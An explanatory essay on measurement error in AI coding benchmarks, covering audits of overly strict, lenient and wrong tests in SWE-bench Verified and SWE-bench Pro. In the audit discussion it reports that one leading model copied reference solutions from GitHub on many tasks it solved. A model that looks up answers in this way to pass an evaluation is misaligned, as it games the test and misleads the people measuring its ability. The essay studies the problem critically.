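OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown clearly supports this for the first two groups, which make up 54.3% of the audited tasks.

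Neither figure applies to the benchmark as a whole. Tests that reject correct answers make models fail, so they will be unusually common in a sample of tasks that a model often fails. Wu and colleagues make this point, as does *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). If the reviewers were right, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the full share could be higher because the audit did not examine the other 362. o3 solved those 362 consistently, so their tests evidently accept at least one solution, but they may reject other correct ones. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's overall error rate at only 5–10%.

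Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and tests from each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks that already had reliable labels, the same pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. These labeled tasks were clear cases, so the error rates on borderline tasks could be higher.

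As expected from the argument about selection, the two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved.

Strict tests affect some models less than others, because a model trained on the original fix may reproduce details that the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

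### Is SWE-bench Pro too strict or too lenient?

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In the first, coding agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

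OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of the implementation that the instructions don't give.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

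All of these problems except low coverage can make a correct patch fail. Low coverage was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the pipeline (about 15% of those it flagged as broken) and in 9.4% according to the engineers (about 28% of those they flagged).

Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites for the 731 tasks is 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had weak tests. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail, or looked up the reference solution, which passes even the most arbitrary test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those without access to GitHub.

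An independent audit instead found lenient tests more often than strict ones. Its author randomly selected 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark, and used Claude to analyse them. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, users were supposed to be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked registration without one.

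The audit also found a test that requires a wrong answer. A program called flipt has an operator that should return true when a value is missing from a list. The number 3 is missing from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test requires the operator to return false. Flipt's developers had written the operator incorrectly and fixed it later. The benchmark's tests come from the earlier version, so an agent that follows the instructions will fail.

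The two audits selected tasks differently. One used a random sample of 100 tasks, which can represent the whole benchmark, though a percentage near 30% is uncertain by about nine points either way. OpenAI started from all 731 tasks, but its engineers saw only those picked out by a filter that relied partly on records of failed attempts. Lenient tests don't cause failures, so the filter was less likely to pick them out. The engineers' higher figure for low coverage also suggests that the agents overlooked some weak tests.

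They may also have applied different standards. The independent auditor complained that SWE-bench Pro's added requirements often go well beyond what the tests check. Counting each unchecked requirement as a gap makes many tests look lenient, even if they cover the feature requested in the original issue.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* found a balance of errors closer to OpenAI's. Among the tasks its team repaired or discarded, the main problem was an unstated requirement in 141 and a contradiction between the instructions and the tests in 15, compared with insufficient tests in 34. But those reviewers mostly read the tests and studied failed runs. SWE-ABS wrote new tests and ran them, which lowered agents' scores on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks by 16.5 points on average. Both errors are common in this benchmark, and which one looks more common depends largely on whether a study starts from patches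 that failed or patches that passed.

Repairing tasks takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flaw that the audits had reported. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. The researchers kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

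Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain, so few of them can still have tests that reject its correct solutions. This result makes the repairs look somewhat better than they are, because the reviewers found tasks to fix or remove partly by looking at Claude Opus 5's failures. But GLM-5.3, whose failures they did not use, solves 95.6%.

### Exact copies of the fix, recorded as failures

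In all these cases, someone had to judge whether the rejected patch was correct. No one has to make that judgement when a patch exactly copies the developer's fix. Nafis found that 33.5% of GPT-4's exact copies were archived as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's on the same bugs.

The patches were evidently fine, because when Nafis reran 80 such copies that had failed, across several models, 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. The archive had recorded most of GPT-4's failures as code that didn't compile, although the same models' other patches for the same bugs usually did compile. Nafis doesn't establish what went wrong.

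Such errors can create a difference between two equally good models. Suppose GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA each fixed the same 100 bugs with exact copies of the developers' fixes. At these rates, the archive would count about 67 of GPT-4's fixes as correct and about 98 of RepairLLaMA's. Using more bugs would measure this false gap more precisely but would not remove it.

A spot check of failed patches would probably miss false rejections. When Nafis re-ran a random sample of other failures from the models with the most rejected copies, 147 of the 152 with a clear result failed again. Most failed patches are wrong, so false rejections can be a small share of all failures and still affect a third of a model's correct patches. To detect this, a researcher has to start from patches known to be correct.

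### What stricter tests cost

Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding tests can't increase the number that pass. Any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. New tests can remove wrong patches, but they can't restore a correct patch that an earlier test rejected, and they may reject other correct patches. Some of the 2,184 patches that Yu and colleagues rejected with SWE-ABS were probably correct, even though the team had already repaired over-specific tests for 53 tasks.

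Whether extra tests are worth running depends on how many wrong patches remain. Suppose the extra tests reject 30% of wrong patches and 2% of correct ones, and we run them on 1,000 patches that passed the original tests.

| Patches that are correct | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 10 |
| 80% | 60 | 16 |
| 95% | 15 | 19 |

In the last row, the extra tests reject more correct patches (19) than wrong ones (15). They may still be worth running on a security fix, where accepting one wrong patch can do more harm than discarding several correct ones. A benchmark that used them would count 966 patches as correct instead of 1,000. That is closer to the true 950, but partly because the tests rejected correct patches. As agents improve, a test suite must become less likely to reject correct patches to remain useful.

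Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used tests written by language models to filter agents' patches on SWT-Bench, a benchmark for writing tests from bug reports. The filter rejected four out of five of the patches that would have passed the benchmark's own tests. Of the patches it kept, 47.8% passed those tests.

Lu and colleagues measured how often tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones on the same tasks in SWEPatchTest. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, wrote tests that reproduced the reference solution's behaviour on 59.29% of tasks, but its tests both did this and judged every collected patch correctly on only 9.21%.

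Judging every patch correctly is a very strict requirement: with about 133 patches per task on average, a test suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would judge them all correctly on only about a quarter of tasks. The average error rates are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but also rejected 50% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74% of wrong patches and 24% of correct ones.

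A task from Caddy, a web server, shows how tests can be both too strict and too lenient. Caddy's `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses that the server should use, and Caddy failed to start if the list had more than one. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests fail on the buggy version and pass on the reference solution. But they also require an error when the list is empty, which the issue doesn't mention, so they reject a patch labelled correct. They don't check the order of the addresses, so they also accept a patch labelled wrong.

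But the issue doesn't mention the order either. Lu and colleagues took their labels from the official tests, which do check the order, so the patch labeled wrong may be another false rejection. Some doubtful labels remained even though the researchers had already excluded tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to the reference solution.

Loosening a test can let wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to relax the questionable requirements in 108 of the tasks they had flagged, then re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61% passed. Because any weaker test lets more patches through, they also had the model loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed.

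The comparison suggests that many of the patches rejected on the flagged tasks were sound. It also shows that repairing a test can easily let in wrong patches. Most of the newly passing patches in the 79 unflagged tasks came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each and found that in four of the five, the patches handled the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. On a flagged task, one relaxed test for pylint would also accept a wrong file path such as `/tmp/pylint`.

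If every patch that passed the relaxed tests were correct, each of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified would be credited with solving 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Correcting a benchmark doesn't always change the rankings this much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged.

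Relaxing the tests would raise scores on SWE-bench Verified by a median of 9 percentage points, whereas SWE-ABS's stronger tests lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. Both corrections are probably too large, since the relaxed tests accept some wrong patches and the stronger tests reject some correct ones. Applying only one correction could make a score less accurate.
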